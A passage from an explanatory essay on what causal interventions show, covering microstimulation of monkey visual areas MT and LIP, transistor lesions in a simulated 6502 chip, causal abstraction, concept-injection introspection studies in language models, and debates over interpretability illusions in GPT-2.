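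No single amount of extra motion explains the effects of stimulating LIP, although they resemble those in MT. In one monkey, the change in choices was equivalent to 2.1 per cent more dots moving towards the target. The change in decision times was equivalent to 4.3 per cent more for choices of that target and 7.7 per cent more for choices of the other. At MT and LIP sites chosen for their similar effects on decision time, stimulation affected choice about seven times as much in MT as in LIP.

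Hanks and colleagues therefore fitted the accumulation model to both experiments and let the current change the drift, the running total or both. In the one monkey that took part in both experiments, the current in MT acted as extra drift, equivalent to 9.3 per cent more dots moving together, with no detectable effect on the starting point. The current in LIP acted as a head start of 16.9 per cent of the distance to the bound, with no detectable effect on drift. In a second monkey, which received only LIP stimulation, the head start was 4.7 per cent.

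This would explain why stimulating LIP has a small effect on choice even though LIP comes later in the process. Extra spikes in MT add to the evidence at every moment, so their effect builds up, whereas extra spikes in LIP add a fixed amount to the total. As a rough check on the size of the LIP effect, Hanks and colleagues estimated that the current in MT had added about 5 spikes a second to each neuron. The firing rate of LIP neurons climbs by about 27 spikes a second over a decision, so another 5 would be 18.5 per cent of the way to the bound, close to the 16.9 per cent they measured. They call the calculation speculative because nobody knows whether the current has the same effect in both areas.

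Stimulating LIP did not simply trigger or speed up eye movements. On trials where the monkey saw only one target and had no decision to make, stimulation never caused an eye movement and changed reaction time by less than 2 milliseconds on average.

The attribution to drift and starting point depends on the model being right. Moving the start towards one bound is mathematically equivalent to bringing that bound closer and pushing the other away, so behaviour cannot show which one the current did. Some errors in the MT experiment also conflict with the simplest version of the model. When weak motion was in the preferred direction but the monkey chose the opposite one, stimulation slowed the response by 45 milliseconds. Extra drift with fixed bounds should have made these errors faster. A model whose bounds move closer together over time can produce slower errors, but Hanks and colleagues used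 fixed bounds and fitted only the times of correct choices.

The experiments also do not establish which cells do the accumulating. The current in LIP flowed throughout each decision, so if the stimulated neurons had been adding up all their input, the extra activity should have built up over time and looked like drift. The current may also have excited neurons in other areas that send fibres to LIP, and several of those areas show the same climbing activity. Hanks and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that the current altered the running total than that LIP computes it.

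### Forcing every transistor in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether someone with enough control over a system could discover its algorithm just by changing each part in turn. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early Apple computers and Atari games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so the researchers could compare what they learned with the right answer.

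The simulated chip contained 3,510 transistors, the switches that perform its operations. Jonas and Kording forced them on one at a time, so that each could no longer switch, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first picture of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped just one, and the remaining 1,560 or so made no difference.

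Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use. A transistor can be necessary for only one of three games because the other two happen not to use that operation during startup.

The interventions were far more precise than microstimulation, but the readout and the task made the results hard to interpret. A game that fails to start looks the same whether the chip has added wrongly, lost its place in the program or read the wrong part of memory. Starting a game also uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, or if they had controlled which instruction it was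 carrying out when they interfered.

The experimenters also had no hypothesis about the algorithm to test. Suppose they had suspected that the chip adds binary numbers column by column, and that a certain wire holds the digit carried from the first column to the second. To add 3 and 1, the chip adds 11 and 01 in binary. The first column gives 0 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 100, or 4. Holding the wire at 0 should make the answer 010, or 2. It should also lower any other sum with a carry from the first column by exactly 2, and leave all other sums unchanged. If these predictions held, the experimenters would have good evidence that the wire holds the carried digit, whereas holding the same wire at 0 while a game starts might only stop the game.

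The theory of causal abstraction precisely defines the limits of damage experiments. Geiger and colleagues describe the high-level model behind such an experiment as having just three variables: the input, the output, and whether the part is intact. A successful experiment shows that the output depends on whether the part is intact. Because the model contains no intermediate steps, even a perfect match with the data gives no evidence about what happens between input and output.

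*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 essay, tells a similar story. An imaginary neuropsychologist collects a hundred hammer-damaged computers and finds that all those with a faulty display have a damaged video card. She has correctly identified a part that the display needs, but she doesn't know how the computer produces a picture.

The comparison is limited because brains are noisier than processors and often keep working when a single cell fails. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too directly, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. The experiments on MT succeeded partly because they avoided the problems with the chip. The monkeys made one kind of judgement, the readouts could change by degrees, and the experimenters knew which direction of motion the stimulated neurons responded to most strongly. The current also reached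 a group of similarly tuned neurons, whereas neighbouring transistors need not have related functions.

### One algorithm in two circuits

Even with a good hypothesis, people may disagree about whether a system contains the proposed variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits for the same–different puzzle about two pairs of pictures.

The first circuit compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair does, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. An experimenter can change B₁ or B₂ directly.

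Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that contains this algorithm in an easily recognisable form. Two neurons respond to the first pair. One is active if the first item has the larger value, and the other is active if the second item does. Both are at zero if the items match, so B₁ corresponds to whether the two neurons have equal values. Another two neurons provide B₂ in the same way. Copying the first two neurons' values from a matching pair has the same effect as setting B₁ to 1.

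The second circuit always gives the same answers as the first but computes them differently. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, holds the final answer, which is computed in one step from all four items. The output C copies D₂.

Suppose the first pair differs and the second pair matches. The correct answer is 0, so the variables have these values:

| | First variable | Second variable | Output |
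|---|---|---|---|
| First circuit | B₁ = 0 | B₂ = 1 | C = 0 |
| Second circuit | D₁ = 0 | D₂ = 0 | C = 0 |

In the first circuit, setting B₁ to 1 changes the answer to 1. In the second, D₁ always carries correct information about the first pair, but setting it to 1 changes nothing because the output depends only on D₂.

One can still find the first algorithm in the second circuit by describing the circuit's variables differently. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 whenever D₁ and D₂ are equal. In the example, both are 0, so B₂ is 1, which correctly indicates that the second pair matches. This works for every input. B₂ exists only as a relation between D₁ and D₂, so no single part of the circuit holds it.

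The new description also changes what counts as an intervention on B₁. To set B₁ to 1, the experimenter has to fix D₁ at 1 and replace the rule for D₂ with one that checks only whether the second pair matches. The output is then 1, as the algorithm predicts. But the experimenter has rewired part of the circuit, which is a much larger change than overwriting one value.

Trained networks usually fall between these cases. In the network that learned the same puzzle, researchers found the algorithm only after rotating the space of activations, which is a modest change of description. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if descriptions can be of any complexity, almost any network implements any algorithm that solves its task.

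Geiger and colleagues do not consider the second circuit an obvious failure. If the aim is only to explain how a system behaves on one fixed set of inputs, the complicated intervention still shows how to control it in terms of the algorithm. They would ask for more from an explanation of a child's or a language model's ability, because people normally want such an explanation to predict behavior on new inputs.

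Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child has a general variable for whether the second pair matches, they should also be able to solve the puzzle with arrows in place of faces. If they can't, the variable may have represented only whether the facial expressions match. An experimenter can therefore support the claim that a variable belongs to the algorithm by showing that the same intervention works on inputs that weren't used to find the variable.

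### Sorting interventions by Marr's levels

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Marr's levels to organise the study of artificial networks. It places activation patching at the implementation level, and puts optogenetics and single-neuron recordings at the same level for brains. For the algorithmic level, it recommends methods from psychology, such as looking for patterns in a model's mistakes or asking it which things are similar.

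He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, also sort methods by level, but they ask researchers to say which level each claim addresses. Their example is a model that matches verbs to subjects. The claim that certain neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural is about implementation, while the claim that the model finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural and then chooses the verb is about the algorithm.

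Labelling the claim is more useful than labelling the method, because one method can support claims about both implementation and algorithm. A study of how Llama adds months described the implementation by identifying 28 of the neurons involved. It also showed part of the algorithm, in which the model finds an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. Applying current to MT and LIP also provided evidence at both levels once the experimenters had measured decision times and fitted a model.

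Interventions can also help when behaviour is consistent with more than one algorithm. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that people may behave as if they follow symbolic rules because the rules describe the problem they are solving, while their brains only approximate the solution by other means. In that case, the rules are correct at the computational level and wrong at the algorithmic level. People could give good answers whether their brains follow the rules or approximate the solution, but an interchange intervention on one of the rules' intermediate results could help distinguish the two.

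The levels can be hard to separate. Researchers disagree, for example, about what counts as the implementation of an artificial network. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, gives Python code on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand as examples of implementations. By that standard, activation patching does not change the implementation, because it changes numbers in a program and would work the same way on any computer. Ku and colleagues instead treat the network's units and connections as the implementation, and acknowledge that the line between the two levels is blurred in neural networks.

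*From cacophony to hierarchy* also argues that Marr's implementation level combines three things: a system's internal causal structure, the functions it serves for an organism, and the organism's interaction with its environment. Patching and microstimulation act on the internal causal structure, so they would not by themselves settle a claim about the other two.

The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels can be just as uncertain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that add numbers as if around a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks' circuits differ, and earlier researchers disagreed about whether the networks solve the problem the same way. The paper identifies a more abstract procedure that all the networks share, and attributes much of the disagreement to comparing models at different levels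 of abstraction. It calls this procedure an algorithm but assigns it to Marr's computational level.

It is hard to tell which level an intervention addresses partly because systems have parts within parts. In the microprocessor, addition is one step in running a game. The adder performs addition in smaller steps, using simpler circuits made of transistors. The wire that holds a carried digit is therefore both part of the implementation of Donkey Kong and a variable in the algorithm for addition. An experimenter has to specify which function they are explaining before anyone can identify the intervention's level.

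### When two networks share an interpretation

If an algorithm can have many implementations, researchers might be able to tell that two networks run the same algorithm before they know what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this. They call an algorithmic description of a network an interpretation, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

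Nobody can list every possible implementation, so the test uses a sample. The researchers first find the parts of each network that affect its performance on the task. They then alter or remove other parts to produce variants, which should still run the same algorithm. Finally, they measure similarity by how well a linear formula can convert one network's activations into another's.

If two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be no more similar to another variant of the first than to a variant of the second. Let p be the share of comparisons in which the two variants of the same network are more similar. The score is

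1 − |2p − 1|

When p is a half, the test cannot distinguish the networks and the score is 1. When variants of the same network are always more similar, p is 1 and the score is 0.

The researchers first tried the test on cases where they knew the answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and converted them into transformers. Four programs sort the list first, and two count the numbers to find duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program scored highly when compared with each other. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected the similarity between different ways of sorting.

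Sun and Toneva next tested how language models complete sentences about John and Mary like those Zhang and Nanda used. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain.

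If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights appear to be such a pair on this task. But the test does not identify the shared algorithm, and it could miss a similarity that a linear formula cannot capture.

The answer also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. An interpretation that specifies every weight fits only identical networks, while one that specifies only the answers fits every network that gives those answers. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction. For example, two programs that sort a list in opposite orders are equivalent if the interpretation says only that they sort the list and then check it, but not if it also specifies the order.

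## Does a changed report show that the represented content changed?

A current in MT could make a monkey answer "right" more often without making the dots look any different. It might lower the monkey's criterion for "right", the amount of evidence the monkey requires before giving that answer. Or it might push the monkey's eyes towards the target on the right, which changes only the response. If the current changes the percept, more of the dots appear to move rightward.

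### The same choices from a different criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such judgements, shows why choices alone cannot separate a changed percept from a changed criterion. It assumes that a stimulus produces some amount of evidence inside the observer, and that noise makes this amount vary from trial to trial. As Shadlen and Kiani explain, inferring anything about the evidence from a choice requires a decision rule that connects the two. The simplest rule is to answer "right" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion c. If the evidence has mean m and a standard deviation of 1, and the current adds an amount e, then

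P(right) = Φ(m + e − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Only the difference between e and c matters, so adding 0.5 to the evidence has exactly the same effect as lowering the criterion by 0.5.

Suppose weak rightward motion gives a mean of 0.5, weak leftward motion −0.5 and strong leftward motion −3. The criterion starts at 0. The monkey then answers "right" on these percentages of trials:

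| What the current does | Weak rightward | Weak leftward | Strong leftward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 31 | 0.1 |
| Adds 0.5 to the evidence | 84 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Lowers the criterion by 0.5 | 84 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Forces "right" on 28% of trials | 78 | 50 | 28 |

It is easy to spot when an intervention forces a response, because the monkey makes mistakes even when the motion is obvious. But testing more strengths of motion would never show whether the intervention added evidence or lowered the monkey's criterion for a response.

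Decision times can help distinguish a lower criterion for one answer from extra evidence for it. In the accumulation model, a lower criterion corresponds to a head start towards that answer. Ditterich and colleagues measured decision times while stimulating MT, and extra evidence explained those times better than a head start did. These results don't show whether the extra evidence changed how the dots looked or entered at a later stage.

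### Late targets and safe bets

To rule out that the current simply pushes the monkey towards a particular movement, experimenters can hide which movement it will need. For example, they could show the dots, switch off the current, and only then show a red target for "right" and a green one for "left", in random positions. A current that pushed the eyes rightward would favour each colour equally often. If the monkey chose red more often, the current must have affected something before the eye movement, though this could have been the monkey's criterion for answering "right".

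Confidence is another readout of the same decision. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, stimulated 63 sites in MT and the nearby motion area MST while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. The monkey could choose this target for a small, certain reward, or choose a direction, which earned a larger reward if it was right and brought a delay of several seconds if it was wrong. An unsure monkey should therefore choose the third target.

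The current made the monkeys take the safe option slightly less often overall, whereas they would have taken it more often if the current had merely confused them. They took it less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more often when the dots moved the opposite way. Across sites, the shift in confidence closely matched the shift in choices, with a correlation of 0.87. Adding real motion to the dots in 42 control sessions had much the same effects.

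The monkeys could also use the safe option to report lower confidence. When the experimenters raised the current to 75 microamps, which excites neurons with many different preferences, accuracy fell and the monkeys took the safe option on 49 per cent of trials instead of 45.

Fetsch and colleagues then estimated the effect of the weaker current using only the monkeys' choices about whether to take the safe option. The current had the same effect as about 11 per cent more of the dots moving together, and this estimate correctly predicted the monkeys' choices of direction. The researchers found no reason in the data to assume that the current also changed how sure the monkeys had to be before they turned down the safe option.

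Even so, the monkey's criterion for choosing "right" could have moved if its confidence moved with it. Suppose the monkey takes the safe option whenever the evidence is within 0.4 of its criterion. Lowering the criterion by 0.5 then lowers the range of doubtful evidence by 0.5 too, and the result again looks like added motion. The wager rules out only a criterion that moves while the range of doubtful evidence stays the same.

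A deliberate change of criterion is also unlikely because the monkeys probably did not distinguish stimulated trials from the others. They developed a bias against the stimulated direction on all trials, including those without current, and so lost rewards that they could have kept by correcting only the stimulated trials. An automatic change of criterion remains possible, and Fetsch and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the monkeys experienced.

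*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* used the same wager and found that suppressing MT neurons with light also biased choices and confidence, though only for a time. The size of such a bias reflects more than how different the stimulus looks. Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues (2015), in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions*, found that electrical stimulation of MT shifted choices less when a larger reward was available. Their control experiments ruled out the possibility that the animals changed strategy only on stimulated trials.

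### What patients say they see

People can describe a change without being given it as a possible answer. Krug and Parker note that stimulating a person's visual cortex rarely produces more than a flash of light when nothing relevant is in view. The most informative reports come from patients who are looking at something during stimulation.

In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites on the underside of an epilepsy patient's temporal lobe while he looked at a doctor. The patient said the doctor's face had turned into someone else's and its features had become distorted, while everything else looked the same. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in a patient who then saw parts of a face on objects such as a box. When they stimulated colour-selective sites, he saw rainbow colours.

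A lower criterion for saying "face" would not explain why a patient sees eyes on a box or a nose out of place. Suggestion is a more serious worry, because the patients know that someone is stimulating their brains. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* addresses this worry with sham stimulation, in which the experimenters follow the same procedure but pass no current. Patients reported distorted faces only with real current, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The paper calls these reports anecdotal, because limits on equipment and clinical time prevented tighter controls.

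A patient's words can also leave it unclear what changed. When a patient says a face "turned into someone else", the face may look different to them, or it may look the same but no longer seem familiar. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes patients who, during stimulation, suddenly could not recognise whose face they were seeing.

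### Asking monkeys to compare faces

Neuroscience News' *Altered Perceptions* describes a 2017 experiment by Sebastian Moeller, Doris Tsao and colleagues on face patches, six small regions of the monkey's temporal lobe that respond most to faces. A monkey looked left to report that two pictures were identical and right to report that they differed. When the experimenters showed the same face twice and stimulated a face patch during the second showing, the monkey almost always answered "different".

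A general bias towards answering "different" probably doesn't explain the monkey's changed reports. Such a bias would have affected judgements of every kind of picture, but the current had no effect on judgements of many objects other than faces, and its effect on faces depended on placing the electrode at the centre of a face patch.

Stimulation changed the monkeys' answers about some objects other than faces, including apples and cartoon houses. Some of these objects did not activate the stimulated patch, so a changed percept of an apple does not show that the stimulated neurons normally represent apples. The answer "different" also does not show what the apple looked like to the monkey. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the patches represent facial identity, but that activity in them can also affect the appearance of objects whose shape is compatible with a face.

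### Searching for a matching picture

Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, tried to find out what such a change looks like. They trained two monkeys to report optogenetic stimulation of the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to objects and faces. In every trial, a picture changed for 150 milliseconds. In half the trials, light excited about a cubic millimetre of cortex during the change. The monkeys got a reward only for correct answers.

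When the experimenters first introduced the changing pictures, the monkeys often mistook them for stimulation. Their false-alarm rates rose from 8 and 5.2 per cent to 39.2 and 37.6 per cent, but they missed real stimulation no more often than before. Within a day they learned to ignore most of the changes.

The researchers then searched for changes to the pictures that the monkeys would mistake for stimulation. One program generated altered pictures, and another selected those that caused the most false alarms without causing more misses. The first program then varied the selected pictures, and the process repeated for about five rounds. The monkeys reported stimulation on about 70 per cent of trials with the final pictures, called perceptograms, although there was no stimulation and they lost a reward for each mistake. They made the same mistake on only about 3 to 6 per cent of trials with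 unselected pictures.

A perceptogram might resemble the effect of stimulation, or it might just make the monkey readier to say "stimulated". Several results favour a resemblance. If any surprise were enough, the largest changes to a picture should have been the most effective, but they were not. Separate searches starting from the same picture and patch of cortex produced similar perceptograms. Stronger light led to perceptograms that differed more from the original picture. When an effective altered image appeared between views of an unrelated picture, the false alarms almost disappeared, so the monkeys were responding to a particular change in a particular picture.

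Shahbazi and colleagues could not strictly rule out that the monkeys had at first confused the changing pictures with a non-visual feeling that something had briefly happened. But many different pictures should match such a feeling, and the searches repeatedly led to similar ones.

In the perceptograms, the effect of stimulating one patch of cortex also depended on which picture the monkey was looking at. According to an object-recognition program, the new objects in perceptograms from one patch had almost nothing in common, and were no more alike than those from different patches. This is evidence against the idea that exciting a neuron always adds its preferred feature to the percept. So even a good picture of one percept does not reveal a fixed content that the stimulated neurons carry regardless of activity in the rest of the cortex.

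### Asking a language model about an injected thought

The monkeys reported only whether stimulation had occurred, but a language model can also report what an intervention seems to be about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept to a model and asked the model whether it noticed. The AI company Anthropic first published the experiment in October 2025.

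To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector v. The prompt in the main experiment told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, Lindsey changed each activation vector h at one layer to

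h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. An answer counted as a hit only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming it. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit on about 20 per cent of trials. The models that Anthropic had released to the public gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At lower strengths the model usually noticed nothing, and at higher ones it often talked about the concept without recognising that anything was unusual.

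A simpler explanation for a correct name is that adding the "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" as usual and then say "bread" because of the injection. The injection would then have changed the response in much the same way as a current that pushes a monkey's eyes towards a target.

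A model that reports an injected thought before it mentions bread cannot have inferred the injection from its own use of the word. The injection also did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", which suggests that it did not simply make "yes" more likely.

The model might also say "yes" because that lets it talk about bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that offered a reward for detection and a penalty for mentioning any concept. The two open models tested still detected some injections and gave no false alarms.

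In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it, so the model did not have to produce the word itself. The model usually called it an accident. If he had added the "bread" vector to the activations before the reply, the model more often said that it had meant to say "bread". Adding the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

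### Noticing that something is unusual

Later experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming the injected concept are largely separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of usable answers at the best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

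Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but when they injected the concept in the middle or late layers, the model mentioned it much less often. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Both results fit the idea that the model first detects something unusual and continued injection then helps it produce the right word.

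Some of the detections were not specific to the model's own state. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this did not happen, an injection led it to say on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so a general readiness to agree does not explain all of the detections.

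False-alarm rates are essential here, as in any detection task. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, before it was trained as an assistant, reported an injection on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected 10.8 per cent of injections at one strength and gave no false alarms. Removing a direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. A lower criterion for saying "yes" would also raise both rates. Because there were no false alarms beforehand, we cannot tell from these figures how much the model's sensitivity improved.

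Macar and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors trigger detection by pointing in a direction that means "yes". If they did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. But for 23.3 per cent of pairs of concepts that the model detected well, moving the activations from one concept towards the other triggered detection, and so did moving them in the opposite direction.

A model could still detect that its state is unusual without detecting that someone has altered its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they altered only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had appeared to detect injections, often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the question offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, the models could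 not reliably distinguish altered prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They also note that a simple check for unusually long activation vectors could detect many injections.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects the results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of detection in the models' logits. Giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, whereas a similar document helped a Qwen model.

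Asking where an injection occurred avoids the problem of the boosted word, because the answer is a position rather than the concept's name. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, and all three models tested identified the position more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The models did poorly when the concept's word appeared at that position without an injection, so the word's meaning alone does not explain the result. But a model could succeed by detecting something unusual at the position, even if it could not identify the concept.

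### Seen or thought

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured how often injecting a concept makes a model say the word for it. They tested six models that take both pictures and text, and asked each what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was. With a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B detected and correctly named 31.3 per cent of injected concepts without also claiming to see them. Under the same injection, it named only 3.3 per cent when the researchers asked for the first word that came to mind. This tendency to say the word does not seem strong enough to explain the higher figure by itself, although the two prompts may differ in how strongly they favour other words. None of the other models showed a similar advantage over the first-word prompt.

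Gemma's reports also did not reliably distinguish thoughts from pictures. At the most effective injection strength, it reported seeing the injected concept in the grey picture on 22.7 per cent of trials. Doubling the strength raised this to 51 per cent. With a slightly reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of pictures of objects. The reported thought was usually something associated with the object, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

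The answer also depended on how the researchers asked about the picture. When they injected objects while models described ordinary photographs, up to 87 per cent of the captions mentioned an object that was not there. The injections changed answers to yes-or-no questions much less. Someone who read only the captions would conclude that the injection had changed what the model represented as being in the photograph, but the yes-or-no answers support that conclusion much less.

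## Can an intervention succeed when the representational claim is false?

A patch can change a network's answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even when the network never normally reaches that answer in the way the hypothesis describes. For example, suppose one activation, a, is 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Raising a second activation, b, would make the network more likely to answer "dog", but b stays at 0 for every picture.

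A picture with a dog produces the state (a, b) = (1, 0), and a picture without one produces (0, 0). Copying the whole state from the first picture (the source) to the second (the base) sets a to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged. But distributed alignment search (DAS) can copy a state's position along a single direction, which might be the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The source's position along v is 1/√2 and the base's is 0, so the patch adds (1/√2)v to the base state and produces (0.5, 0.5). Raising b to 0.5 makes the network more likely to answer "dog". The patch uses information from a to change b, although nothing in the network connects the two.

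*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls b a dormant direction and the apparent discovery of a "dog" variable an interpretability illusion. In the paper's toy network, an input x produces three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The network copies x to its output through the third neuron. When x is 1, patching the third neuron from a run where x is 5 changes the output to 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two neurons instead turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5, so someone who looked only at the output could not tell the false variable from the real one.

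### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use this signal to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier research had found it contributes little to the task.

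The researchers used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the name's position, first in this MLP and then in the last token's vector after layer 8, which contains the results of all the layers up to that point. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent means that, after the patch, the right name's logit was on average no higher than the wrong name's.

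| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The token's whole vector | 123.6% |
| The direction found in the token's vector | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right answer. Most of the single-direction effect also depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The direction in the token's vector passed both checks.

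An MLP's activation space can contain many such false directions. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original direction.

Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact at layers where causal tracing had not located it. Makelov and colleagues showed that the editing method ROME often acts much like an intervention on one direction in an MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a layer,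 even if that layer had not stored the fact.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that a network's states normally vary in some directions that later layers ignore. A direction that faithfully describes this variation may therefore include an ignored part, and removing that part can weaken a good intervention.

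They demonstrate this with the third neuron of the toy network, which does carry x. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 to x = 1 along the remaining direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to show that the neuron does not carry x.

The calculation assumes that the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. The false direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. This network's output depends on only one combination of its neurons, so patching that combination always copies the answer. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test can distinguish real variables from false ones.

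Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of trials, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the token's vector. A 50 per cent reduction in logit difference can also be trivial in practice, such as when the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov's group had argued that several components contribute to the signal, so one of them can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

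The experiments on facts have a clearer weakness, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. The search only had to find a direction that produced the other answer, and Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do that.

None of these objections explains why patching the whole MLP failed to move the answer the same way. If the MLP normally passed on the name's position, we would expect replacing all its activations to have at least some of the effect of replacing one direction. Two parts of the MLP might both carry the position and normally cancel each other out, but Makelov's group considers it unlikely that this happens in many components. Wu's group would regard such a pair as a discovery about the network's structure rather than an illusion, but it still would not support the claim that this MLP helps GPT-2 choose the name.

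### Choosing a verb by the subject's gender

Researchers can test whether a method can confirm false claims by applying it to one. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the claim that a language model chooses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. If that were true, the model would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are", which competent models do not do.

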